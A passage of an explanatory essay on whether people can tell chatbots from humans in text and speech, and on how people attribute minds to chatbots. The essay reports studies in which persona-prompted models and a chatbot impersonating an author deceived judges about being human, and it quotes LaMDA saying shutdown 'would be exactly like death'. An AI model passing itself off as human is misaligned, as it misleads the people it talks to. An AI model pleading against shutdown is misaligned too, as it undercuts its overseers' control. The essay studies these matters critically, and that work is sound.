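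Even on that reading, people did better than chance. They would have marked 66% of the humans as human but only about 25% of the machines, which gives a d′ of about 1.1, close to the figure for ELIZA in 2024. These chatbots most likely did so much worse than GPT-4.5 because they were weaker models that wrote too much, though the group setting may also have helped people tell them from humans.

### Can people recognise a friend's texts?

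Judges in a standard Turing test chat with strangers, so they lack the familiarity that would let them recognize "ok." from a particular friend as a worrying sign. The Personal Imitation Game lets judges use that familiarity by having them chat with a friend and an impersonator and pick out the friend. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, first tried it with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. All three spent up to ten minutes discussing an invented emergency, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper.

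Judges picked the real friend over the human impersonator in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 73%, so the result is consistent with both guessing and a fairly good ability to recognise a friend. The rules made the task harder than it would be in real life, because judges could not ask personal questions, such as what they had given the friend for a birthday, and had to rely mostly on style and personality.

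In interviews afterwards, participants most often mentioned word choice, typing habits such as emoji and unusual spellings, and whether the person seemed organised or outgoing. They rarely mentioned how quickly someone replied. Impersonators knew the same habits and could copy them. The judges were wrong every time in the closest group and right every time in the next two closest. Knowing someone well may help the judge and the impersonator about equally, but ten groups are too few to be sure.

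Wellyanto and colleagues then built a chatbot to impersonate the paper's lead author. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired, his personality test results, a short autobiography, notes on his writing style and access to 434,085 messages from ten years of conversations. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that an AI was involved.

In ten rounds, the judge chose between the chatbot and a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and picked the chatbot seven times. In another 20 rounds, the author himself competed with the chatbot, and judges picked him 13 times. Neither result differs significantly from chance (the confidence intervals are 40% to 89% for the chatbot and 43% to 82% for the author). The experiment therefore can't show that the chatbot imitates him better than his friends do, or that his friends can tell it from him.

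The friends' comments suggest that the chatbot had learned the author's habits but overdid them. One friend noticed too many emoji, and another noticed the same greeting three times in the same format. A third said that the author does write "let's gooooo", but usually at the end of a conversation. His friends seemed to know when he used an expression as well as which expressions he used. People learn this over years of texting someone, so it doesn't help them tell whether a stranger is a chatbot.

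The friends' reactions also show how much a Turing test depends on warning people. When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, only six of the 20 said they had suspected it. Slow or regular replies did not give the chatbot away, since it took about 25 seconds to answer and people took a median of 26. Judges in a Turing test know that a machine is taking part and spend the whole conversation looking for it. Jones and Bergen therefore think that people are probably easier to deceive in ordinary life than in their tests.

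### Do people do better when they can hear the speaker?

If text hides the evidence that would reveal a machine, judges should do better with speech. The best available comparison is *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine speech-to-speech systems, including spoken versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. These chatbots listen to a person and answer aloud. The researchers recorded volunteers talking to them and collected conversations between people. In an online game, 397 judges listened to recordings and decided whether the second speaker was human, making 2,968 judgments.

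The judges were right 73% of the time. They recognised 84% of the speech systems as machines and called 70% of the real people human, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. No system came close to passing. Judges called the best one human 31% of the time and the worst one 7%.

Li and colleagues also used text-to-speech programs to read scripts of complete conversations aloud. Some scripts were lightly edited versions of real human conversations, and others came from GPT-4o. Judges identified 64% of these recordings as artificial, for a d′ of about 0.9. The voices probably gave many of them away, since some of the words had come from people. But judges identified the speech-to-speech systems even more easily, so voice quality cannot be the only explanation.

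A separate group of raters scored the conversations on 18 features. The speech systems came close to people in logic and in remembering what the other speaker had said. They did worse on rhythm, stress and emotion, and they rarely hesitated or said "um". They were also too formal and agreed too eagerly, which a reader could notice just as well in a transcript.

Judges usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in typed conversation, but they usually recognised a machine when they heard one. The two experiments differed in almost everything else too, so the change from text to speech may not explain the large difference in results.

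| | Text: Jones and Bergen (2026), main test | Speech: Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B, plus weaker ones for comparison | Nine speech systems from 2025 or earlier |
| Instructions | A detailed young character who uses slang | At most a short role or a request to sound human |
| Judge's part | Asks questions and reads the replies | Listens to a recording of other people's conversation |
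| Length | Up to 5 minutes | Usually 20 to 60 seconds |
| Decision | Which of two witnesses is human | Whether one speaker is human |
| Pauses | Depend on the length of the messages | Evened out by the researchers |

The instructions alone might account for much of the gap between text and speech. When GPT-4o had no persona in the text test, judges picked the human 79% of the time, a d′ of about 1.1. That is much closer to the 1.5 for speech than to the result for GPT-4.5 with a persona. A speech system with an equally well-chosen persona and a matching voice might do far better than the ones Li and colleagues tested. The newest speech systems may already sound more natural.

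Whether the judge takes part in the conversation also matters. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave people transcripts of earlier Turing tests. These readers judged GPT-4 to be human more often than the real people, whereas judges who questioned their witnesses live in the 2024 test more often picked the real people as human. Someone who only reads or listens cannot follow up a suspicious answer. The judges of speech could only listen and still did well, so they might do even better in a live call.

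Experience also seemed to help with speech. The judges most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. Jones and Bergen found no such advantage in their three-party text games. Perhaps people can learn what an artificial voice sounds like, while the cues they learn from text go out of date when someone writes a better prompt. This is only a guess, because the studies used different judges and different tasks.

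### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether text itself makes machines harder to spot, researchers would have to vary only the medium. They could randomly assign judges to a live typed chat or a live voice call, with the same model, persona, kind of human witness and time limit. They would also need to report how often judges called the humans human and how often they called the machines human. Otherwise, judges who are more inclined to call any voice human could appear to be worse at recognising machines.

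Keeping the words the same is hard because people word things differently when they type. Every witness could type, with half of the judges hearing the messages read aloud. This would isolate the effect of adding a voice, but an artificial voice would make the human witnesses sound like machines, and a human reader would make the machines sound like people. A voice can also change whether listeners think a person wrote the words. Witnesses could instead type in one condition and speak in the other. That is closer to real life, but any difference would combine the effect of the voice with the effect of speaking instead of typing.

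The experiment would also have to be much larger than most recent ones. Suppose judges in a three-party test really pick the human 60% of the time in text and 70% in speech. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 360 independent games in each medium, ten times as many as in the whole Finnish test.

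## Does a chatbot seem to have more of a mind in text or in speech?

People are more likely to think a human composed a message when they hear it read aloud than when they read it. Schroeder and Epley found this in the four experiments of *Mistaking Minds and Machines* (2016). They reasoned that changes in pace and pitch convey thought and feeling, and that words without these cues are easier to mistake for a machine's.

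In the first experiment, people read or heard speeches that humans had composed, and said whether they thought the author was a human or a computer. Only 53.6% of readers said human, compared with 80.8% of listeners. In the second experiment, people read a computer-generated text or heard an actor read it aloud, and 32.3% of readers and 60.0% of listeners thought a human had composed it.

Some participants in these two experiments watched a silent video of a person speaking, with the words in subtitles. Seeing the speaker did not make them more likely to infer a human author than people who only read the text.

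The third experiment used job pitches, and people were again more likely to think a human had written the words when they heard them than when they read them. The fourth tested which part of the voice mattered. When the speaker used a flat voice, without the usual changes in pace and intonation, listeners were no more likely than readers to think a human had written the script.

### Does a voice make judges more accurate?

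d′ is calculated from how often people said "human" about human work and how often they said it about a computer's work. The first two experiments together provide both rates. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the percentages above them.

| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Human speeches judged to be by a human | 53.6% | 80.8% |
| Computer-generated text judged to be by a human | 32.3% | 60.0% |
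| d′ | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy if half the messages came from computers | 61% | 60% |

The voice raised the share of "human" answers by about 27 percentage points for the human speeches and 28 for the computer's text. It therefore shifted people's response bias toward "human" but barely changed their ability to tell the two apart. Listeners mistook people for computers less often than readers did, but they mistook the computer for a person more often.

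These d′ values are rough, because the human speeches and the computer's text came from separate experiments and differed in more than who wrote them. For example, if the computer's text was clumsy, it would have been easy to identify in either medium. Comparing text with audio is somewhat more reliable, since both use the same two sets of material, but a gap of 0.07 is too small to suggest that listeners were better than readers at telling human from computer.

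Listeners also had little reason to do better. An actor can read a computer's script as naturally as a person's, so listeners can't tell from the actor's voice who wrote it. They correctly recognised the voice as human but wrongly assumed that the speaker had come up with the words. In the speech-to-speech test by Li and colleagues, by contrast, the machines produced their own voices, and judges could recognise most of them (d′ of about 1.5). A voice can help to expose a machine only if the machine produces some part of that voice. As artificial voices become more natural, chatbots should gain more of the advantage that the actor gave to the computer's script.

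Schroeder and Epley had participants judge who had composed the words, which is a question about humanness. Their later paper with Kardas, *The Humanizing Voice*, comes closer to mind attribution. People who heard someone defend an opinion on a divisive issue thought the speaker was more mentally capable than did people who read the same content, particularly when they disagreed with it. But everyone knew the speaker was human. Someone who talks to a chatbot may notice the same lively intonation and attribute it to good engineering rather than to a mind.

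### When the chatbot has its own voice

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that users opened up less to a chatbot when they talked to it aloud than when they typed. This is the opposite of what might be expected if voice makes a chatbot seem more like a person. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type to the ordinary version, speak to a version with a neutral, professional voice, or speak to one with an engaging, expressive voice.

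People who typed disclosed more about themselves than people who spoke, and their conversations contained more signs of emotion, such as sharing problems and seeking support. People spent less time typing, though, averaging 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one.

Fang and colleagues suggest that users reading a chatbot's messages can imagine whatever voice or personality feels most comfortable, whereas an audible voice imposes one. This resembles Walther's idea that people fill in what text leaves out, often favourably. If readers do supply part of a chatbot's personality, users should disagree more about the personality of a text chatbot than about that of a speaking one.

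Privacy may be a simpler explanation, as people can type about a painful subject on a train but may not want to say it aloud. The chatbots' replies also differed. Classification software found empathetic responses in 47% of messages from the text version, 43% from the engaging voice and 29% from the neutral voice. The researchers had given the two voice versions special instructions, which changed what they said as well as how they sounded. Users may have disclosed more in text because the text chatbot's replies encouraged it.

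The trial's main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people in the voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. The differences in dependence were 0.07 and 0.11 points on a five-point scale. The advantages faded among heavy users. Adjusting for time also complicates the comparison, because the voice itself may have led people to talk longer.

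None of these outcomes measures how much of a mind people attributed to the chatbot. Participants were also asked whether the chatbot seemed affected by their emotions, which is close to a question about experience. Those who thought so were slightly more dependent on it at the end. This correlation across participants does not show whether typing or speaking made the belief more common. The trial is better evidence that people can have intimate conversations by text than that text makes a chatbot seem to have more of a mind.

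Some evidence on how the medium affects mind attribution comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared people's responses to an artificial partner with their responses to a human partner who performed equally well. The artificial partners included robots and virtual characters as well as chatbots.

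People generally credited the artificial partner with less agency than the human. The gap was 1.25 standard deviations face to face and 0.37 through a computer. These two gaps differed significantly from each other, although the smaller one was not significantly different from zero. People also saw a smaller difference in competence through a computer (0.28, compared with 0.71 face to face).

This fits the idea that a screen hides some of the differences between people and machines. However, the face-to-face figure for agency comes from only four studies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 2.33. A machine met in person is also a robot, whose body may look obviously mechanical, and Zhou and colleagues found that artificial partners seemed less competent mainly when they looked different from the human ones. Interaction through a computer can include speech and moving faces,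 so the comparison cannot separate text from voice.

### Does talking to a chatbot make it seem to have a mind?

Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States and found that 67% attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT. The more people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it, the University of Waterloo reports. Colombatto took this as a sign of the power of language, since "a conversation alone" can suggest a mind. But people who already think ChatGPT is conscious may simply enjoy using it more.

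In *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026) studied how exposure to language models and differences between individuals affect the minds people attribute to them. Pazhoohi concluded in a Psychology Today article about the work that familiarity may make these systems seem less like tools and more like social actors, "at least in certain contexts", which is not quite the same as making them seem able to feel.

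Exposure to language models may also change what people think a mind is. In a 2025 thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs found that after such exposure people rated their own agency and experience higher, but were less inclined to think that only humans have these capacities. This makes ratings before and after a conversation harder to compare. Someone who rates a chatbot higher on thinking after a conversation may be more impressed with the chatbot, or may now see thinking as less special.

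*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a longer trial, offers more detail about who sees a mind in a text chatbot. It randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Both groups therefore typed on their own devices, but only the Replika group had a conversation. The 155 people who completed the trial were split almost equally between the groups.

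After one, two and three weeks, participants rated the chatbot or the games on 22 items covering experience, agency, consciousness and how humanlike it seemed. At the start, they had also rated their agreement with statements such as "I want or need company right now", which Guingrich and Graziano used to measure the desire to connect.

| Correlation with average anthropomorphism | Replika group | Word-game group |
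|---|---|---|
| Desire to connect on day 1 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Loneliness on day 1 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Reported effect on the person's social life | 0.52 | 0.33 |

People who wanted company at the start anthropomorphised Replika more, but not the word games. A standard test suggests that a gap this large between the two correlations would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. This supports the claim by Epley and colleagues that the need for company is one cause of anthropomorphism. It also suggests that the need has this effect only when something offers some prospect of company, which word games do not.

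Loneliness made no such difference. Guingrich and Graziano think this may be because some lonely people withdraw from others. Jacobs did find a link between loneliness and mind attribution, but only for experience, not agency, and it depended on people's previous exposure to language models. Guingrich and Graziano combined experience and agency in one score, which could have hidden a link with experience alone.

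The last row of the table is harder to interpret. People who anthropomorphised Replika more reported a greater effect on their social lives, but so did people who anthropomorphised the word games more, and the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. The researchers argue that people who anthropomorphise a chatbot use the same social thinking with it as with humans, so conversations with it affect their relationships more. But some people may just choose higher numbers on questionnaires, or like whatever they have been asked to do every day. Over the three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

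The trial mainly shows which people were inclined to see a mind in Replika. Participants first rated it after a week of use, so the ratings cannot show how their opinions changed when they began talking to it. People who already believed AI had agency, or had a positive attitude towards it, anthropomorphised Replika more.

### How much depends on what people have heard

People have usually heard something about a chatbot before they use it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short description could affect how people attribute minds to chatbots without any conversation. They made three videos, each under five minutes long and based on a different way Dennett thought people could explain a complicated system.

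One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they are good for. The third used the intentional stance and presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same narrator, similar graphics and the same basic explanation of how models learn from data.

In the first experiment, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or no video. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities. Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities into three groups whose ratings rose and fell together.

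| Average rating | Companion video | Other videos or none |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions or being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings of both cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point. It did not persuade viewers that language models get tired, so viewers were not just rating everything higher. The emotional group also includes having intentions and holding beliefs, which are closer to agency than to feeling.

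Participants may partly have been repeating what they had just heard. Chen and colleagues checked this by removing the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, and the difference remained, which makes simple repetition less likely. However, viewers could have guessed that the researchers thought of language models as minds, and adjusted their other answers to match.

The machine and tool videos did not lower people's ratings. The emotional ratings were already near the bottom of the scale, but the cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall. Perhaps people think that a machine can remember and reason, so learning how it works gives them no reason to deny that it does. Among the videos' other effects, people who watched the tool video trusted the output of language models more (4.77) than people who watched the companion video (4.31).

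Nine months later, in August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect. For these ten capacities, the average cognitive rating had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22, while the emotional rating had hardly changed. This does not fit the simple idea that people credit models with more of a mind as the technology spreads and improves, though the two samples may have differed in other ways.

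This time participants also answered factual questions with the help of prepared responses from an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, which gave people good reason to think less of its abilities. Some participants rated the mental capacities before this task and others afterwards. Among people who had seen the companion video, the cognitive rating was 5.83 before the task and 5.41 after. The result was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that poor performance can partly undo the effect of a flattering description.

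Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave people news stories that described language models either in human terms or as computation, and found no difference in the minds they attributed to the models. The study had 529 participants, so its size does not obviously explain the different result. A news story with a human metaphor may be weaker than a video that argues for companionship. Across all of Stone's participants, ChatGPT scored higher for thinking than infants, animals and robots, but not higher than adults. For experience, it scored lower than everything except robots.

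People who talk with a chatbot can compare what they were told about it with their own evidence. In Banks and Li's experiment, some participants asked the Replika character Jackie whether it had a mind or considered itself alive. On average, experience ratings rose by 0.11 points among people who had read that Jackie had a mind and fell by 0.22 among people who had read that it had none. The difference could be due to chance, but only 46 people took part, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Chen and colleagues found.

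There is therefore better experimental evidence that a five-minute video causes mind attribution than that a short text conversation does. Conversation doesn't necessarily matter less, because the studies differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues had many more participants than Banks and Li, and asked about language models in general, so participants could imagine an impressive one. A person talking to a particular chatbot also sees its mistakes.

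### Similar behaviour, less credit

The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues shows, across many kinds of interaction, that people can treat a machine much as they treat a person and still have a lower opinion of its mind. The table gives some of the results as Hedges' g, the difference in standard deviations between responses to artificial and human partners. A negative number means the artificial partner received less of the response measured. A difference of around 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

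| Response | Difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting the partner with agency | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Behaving generously or helpfully | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Sensing social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Trusting the partner, as shown by behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |
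| Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

People relied on artificial partners, confided in them and were satisfied with them about as much as they were with human partners. But they credited artificial partners with less agency and treated them less generously. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people consider artificial partners as useful as human ones, but less valuable in their own right.

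Self-disclosure is a poor measure of mind attribution. People also write private thoughts in diaries, and they may tell a chatbot something precisely because they think nobody is there to judge them. Generosity is an imperfect measure too. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. People may keep the money when the other player is a program only because a program cannot spend it.

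Some of the gaps came from studies in which people only imagined an interaction. People held an imagined artificial partner less responsible than an imagined human, by 0.63 standard deviations. When they interacted with a partner, the gap was 0.19 and not statistically significant, though only three studies measured this. Artificial partners were also rated well below humans on qualities such as rapport and empathy in imagined interactions (−0.71), but level with them in real ones (0.08). Surveys that describe a chatbot may therefore underestimate how people respond when they talk to one.

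The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between 2003 and 2024, so many used simple programs or a hidden person posing as the machine. People may credit today's language models with more agency. Zhou and colleagues also did not include experience, on which people usually rate machines lowest, among the 23 types of response they analysed.

### Are users only pretending?

People who confide in chatbots but deny that chatbots can feel may be engaging in make-believe. The philosopher Kendall Walton, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), described make-believe as a game with props. Children who agree that every tree stump in a wood is a bear might run from a stump and warn each other about it without believing that it is a bear. Similarly, a user could treat a chatbot's messages as props in a game in which somebody is speaking.

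Make-believe can be a convenient way to convey facts, not just a form of play. Walton pointed out that someone can explain where an Italian town is by saying that it lies on the arch of the boot, without believing that Italy is a boot. Fintan Mallory (2023) applied this idea to chatbots in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. On this view, a user who says "ChatGPT thinks I should take the earlier train" is using a fiction about a thinker to talk about the program's actual output and whether it is a good guide to the trains.

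The account explains fairly well how people can feel close to a character like Jackie while rating its capacity for experience near the bottom of the scale. It also explains why some of Guingrich and Graziano's participants attributed mental states to word games, perhaps treating the game as an opponent. It fits the contrast between self-disclosure and generosity in the meta-analysis, because confiding in a fictional friend can still help people sort out their thoughts, but there is little point in giving one real money.

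If users treat a chatbot as a fictional character, that may also explain why text doesn't put it at a great disadvantage. Users can imagine its voice, as readers do with characters in a novel. When a chatbot speaks, its voice is already set, as in a performed play. Speech could therefore make the character more vivid without making anyone more likely to believe that it exists. Schroeder and Epley's results would then be a poor guide to chatbots that people know are chatbots, because their participants were trying to work out who had really written the words rather than playing along with a fiction.

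Make-believe is a less convincing explanation for changes in what people say they believe. Participants in Chen and colleagues' first experiment rated language models in a survey, with no character to play along with, and the companion video still raised their ratings. People who had watched any of the videos were also more confident in their ratings than people who had watched none (4.95 out of 7, against 4.47). They seem to have been forming an opinion more than joining a game, though they could still have meant a confident answer figuratively.

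Some users clearly aren't pretending. Blake Lemoine said publicly that he believed LaMDA was sentient, and Google fired him in 2022. Other users may start by playing along and gradually become unsure whether they are still pretending. A single rating of the chatbot's mind cannot show when that happens.

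## What can a reader reasonably conclude from text alone?

To judge whether a cue in a message is good evidence about its sender, a reader needs to know how often machines produce it and how often people do. Perfect spelling, for example, suggests a machine only if machines spell perfectly more often than people do. Statisticians divide the rate for machines by the rate for people to get a likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours "machine", one below 1 favours "person", and a ratio of exactly 1 means the cue doesn't help.

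The reader also needs a starting estimate of how likely the sender is to be a chatbot. Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 30% of its customer chats and staff handle the rest. A customer asks about a refund, and a long reply appears instantly. The chatbot opens 40% of its chats this way. Staff, who can paste in saved answers, do so in 5% of theirs, so the chatbot is eight times as likely to open a chat like this. Another customer waits twenty seconds and gets "hiya, just having a look for you". The chatbot opens 50% of its chats in this style and staff open 60% of theirs, a ratio of five to six. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 chats, using these invented figures.

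| First reply | From the chatbot (300 chats) | From staff (700 chats) | Chance that it came from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and instant | 120 | 35 | 120 ÷ 155 = 77% |
| Casual, after twenty seconds | 150 | 420 | 150 ÷ 570 = 26% |

The same calculation works with odds. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying by eight gives 24 to 7, or 77%. The casual reply hardly changes the estimate, although many readers would probably feel sure a person had typed it.

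How likely a reader thought a machine was before seeing a cue matters as much as the cue. If only one in 1,000 messages from a friend's number came from a machine, a long, instant reply would raise the chance that a machine wrote it to just under 1%, and it's more likely that the friend pasted something in.

Readers can multiply the likelihood ratios for several cues only if the cues are unrelated. One line in a persona prompt can produce slang, missing capitals and typos together, so a reader who counts them as three separate signs of a person will be far too confident.

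### What happens when machines copy people

If the shop's chatbot used to open only 6% of its chats in the casual style, staff were ten times as likely to use it, and a casual reply had about a 4% chance of coming from the chatbot. After the shop changed the chatbot's instructions, that chance rose to 26%. If the chatbot matched the staff's 60%, the chance would be 30%, the same as the customer's estimate before reading anything.

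Imitation can also go too far. If the chatbot opened 90% of its chats casually, a casual opening would become evidence of a machine and raise the chance of one to 39%. Something similar happened in Wellyanto and colleagues' study, where the lead author's friends noticed that his imitator used too many emoji.

Long, instant replies might remain good evidence that the writer is a chatbot, but they will become rare if a shop slows its chatbot down. A customer who relies on them will then fail to recognize most chatbots.

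Real cues tend to be much weaker than eight to one. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) studied job, dating and home-rental profiles, some taken from real sites and others generated by language models of the time. Workers who were not asked about AI marked 12.7% of the AI profiles as repetitive, compared with 7.1% of the human ones. They found grammatical errors in 14.8% of the AI profiles and 19.6% of the human ones. If a reader starts with a 30% estimate that a machine wrote a profile, repetitive text would raise that estimate to about 43%, and a grammatical error would lower it to about 24%.

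Across six experiments, 4,600 people tried to identify which profiles AI had written. In the three main experiments they were right 50 to 52% of the time, and neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped much. However, their answers agreed slightly more often than by chance, which suggests that they shared some mistaken rules. They took long words as a sign of AI, although people had written most of the profiles with long words. They also took mentions of family as a sign of a human writer, although human profiles didn't mention family any more often. They tended to answer "AI" when they saw bad grammar, whereas judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests often took mistakes as a sign of a human.

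A simple program labeled a profile as AI-written if at least a third of the workers had marked it as repetitive or nonsensical, and it was right 58.8% of the time. The text therefore contained some usable evidence, and participants would have done better to ignore most of their other rules. Jakesch and colleagues then used the participants' rules to select AI profiles that should seem human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

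The language models in these experiments predate ChatGPT, and readers have had years of practice since, which may help some of them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) cites a study which found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect AI text accurately. But in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), researchers warned some writers that software would scan their work for AI, and judges then rated those writers' work as slightly more human. The warned writers had relied on the chatbot about as much as the others, so the judges must have been responding to something other than how much the writers used AI.

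### Does the text show a mind?

A customer who correctly concludes that a chatbot wrote a reply still doesn't know whether the chatbot has a mind, and a cue that is good evidence on one question may be useless on the other. A friend who takes three hours to answer was doing something in that time, such as sitting in a meeting or wondering how to say no. A chatbot's twenty-second pause may be a preset delay, like those the airline Lufthansa designed. Some pauses occur because the model is working on a hard question, but the user usually can't tell these from preset delays or delays caused by a busy server.

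In an *Aeon* essay reprinted by York University's YFile (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a deeper difficulty, starting with how scientists look for pain in animals. An octopus or a crab can't report pain, so researchers look for behaviour that pain normally produces, such as tending a wound or giving up something valued once a harmful stimulus becomes severe enough. Each sign makes pain more probable, because an animal without pain would have less reason to behave that way.

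Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including many descriptions of fear and pain and much discussion of which ones people find believable. A model trained to produce what a person might write can therefore produce a convincing plea whether or not it feels anything. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem, and they stress that it doesn't require any intention to deceive. LaMDA wrote that being turned off "would be exactly like death for me", but a model without feelings would be about as likely to write that as a model with them.

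They consider a harder case, in which a user asks for a soldering iron advertisement and the model replies that it is miserable and wants recognition as a person. This plea seems more persuasive because nobody asked for it, but the training data also includes stories and essays about such pleas, including their own. Bodily signs have the same weakness when engineers copy them. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces so that medical students can learn how hard to press. The robot only converts pressure into a programmed expression.

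One proposed solution is to test only systems that were never trained on writing about consciousness. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) points out that a language model trained without such writing would presumably not understand the test. Andrews and Birch would rather study many animals to find out which internal features go with feeling, then look for those features in machines. They admit that current theories of consciousness aren't ready for this.

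The gaming problem weakens a chatbot's denials of sentience as evidence, as well as its pleas. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026), the model Qwen3-32B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.97 when asked whether humans are sentient and 0.12 when asked about itself. A separate classifier trained on the model's internal activity gave similar results (0.98 and 0.07). This is some evidence that the model was not hiding a different answer, but much weaker evidence that it feels nothing, since training on human writing could produce a sincere-looking "no" as easily as a "yes".

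*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects that people judge one another's minds by behaviour too. If a machine behaved exactly like a person, someone who doubted its consciousness would have to doubt everyone else's or explain why they judge the machine differently. But people also know that other humans have brains and bodies like their own, and that a child cries from pain long before reading about it. The objection also concerns a perfect mimic, and a text chatbot shows only a small part of what a person does.

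*Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) makes the more modest argument that behaviour can be some evidence of experience without settling the matter. It argues that a perfect imitation would require somebody to predict and program every relevant response, including responses to situations nobody had foreseen. This reasoning works against a machine that looks up stored answers, but it is less convincing against language models, which can apply patterns from their training to new situations without anyone programming the response.

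Text is better evidence of reasoning than of feeling. A program can describe a toothache without feeling one, but it can't regularly solve new problems unless something in it works out the answers. Suppose a user types in four people's working hours, two train timetables and a restaurant's opening times, and the chatbot finds the only evening when they can all meet. The user can check the answer. If the chatbot keeps succeeding when the details change, it is unlikely to be repeating memorised text. This is evidence that the chatbot has some of the capacities that make up agency, such as planning, in the sense of being able to do the task, though it doesn't show that the chatbot experiences anything when it plans.

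Reinecke describes an experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people watched moving shapes and wrote down what happened. All but one described the shapes as if they were alive, with intentions such as chasing or escaping. One explanation is that our ancestors could die if they mistook a predator for the wind, while the opposite mistake did them little harm. A habit that developed to avoid the more dangerous mistake would produce many false alarms, so a strong impression of a mind is poor evidence that there is one.

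### Messages that people send and AI drafts

Increasingly, a message may come from both a person and a machine. A friend may feel sorry, ask ChatGPT for an apology, change two words and press send. In 2020 Hancock, Naaman and Levy defined AI-mediated communication as communication between people in which a program modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf. A reader who correctly recognises AI wording in such a message would still be wrong to conclude that no person was involved.

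An apology is weaker evidence of how the sender feels if someone else drafted it. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested whether readers judge messages written with AI help this way. They asked 119 people to imagine a message from a friend called John about a community event that had gone badly. John either apologised or blamed the reader. Some participants also saw a note saying that parts of the message "were written with the help of AI". Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did.

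Khadpe and colleagues divided the "warm" rating by the sum of the two ratings, which gives much the same information as a likelihood ratio. The apology scored 0.75 without the note, so readers thought a warm person was roughly three times as likely as a cold one to send it. With the note it scored 0.50, so readers could infer nothing about John's warmth from it. The blaming message's score rose from 0.39 to 0.50, though chance could explain that change.

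A second study, with 280 people, added messages in which John thanked the reader or bragged. The table shows how warm John seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

| John's message | No note | Note about AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The note made John seem less warm when he apologised or gave thanks, but made no significant difference when he bragged or laid blame. A general dislike of people who use AI should have lowered all four ratings. Asked why John had used AI, participants most often guessed that he needed help finding the words. Only nine of their 145 coded explanations concerned a lack of regard for the other person. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises research in which recipients were less charitable, taking AI help as a sign of little effort and insincerity.

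GPT-4 had written every message, including those without a label. Readers treated an unlabelled apology as good evidence of John's warmth because they assumed he had written it himself. As more people use AI to write, that assumption becomes less safe, so even an unlabelled apology should be weaker evidence of warmth. Someone who is sincerely sorry may have to show it in a way that takes more effort, such as phoning.

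### People wrongly suspected of using AI

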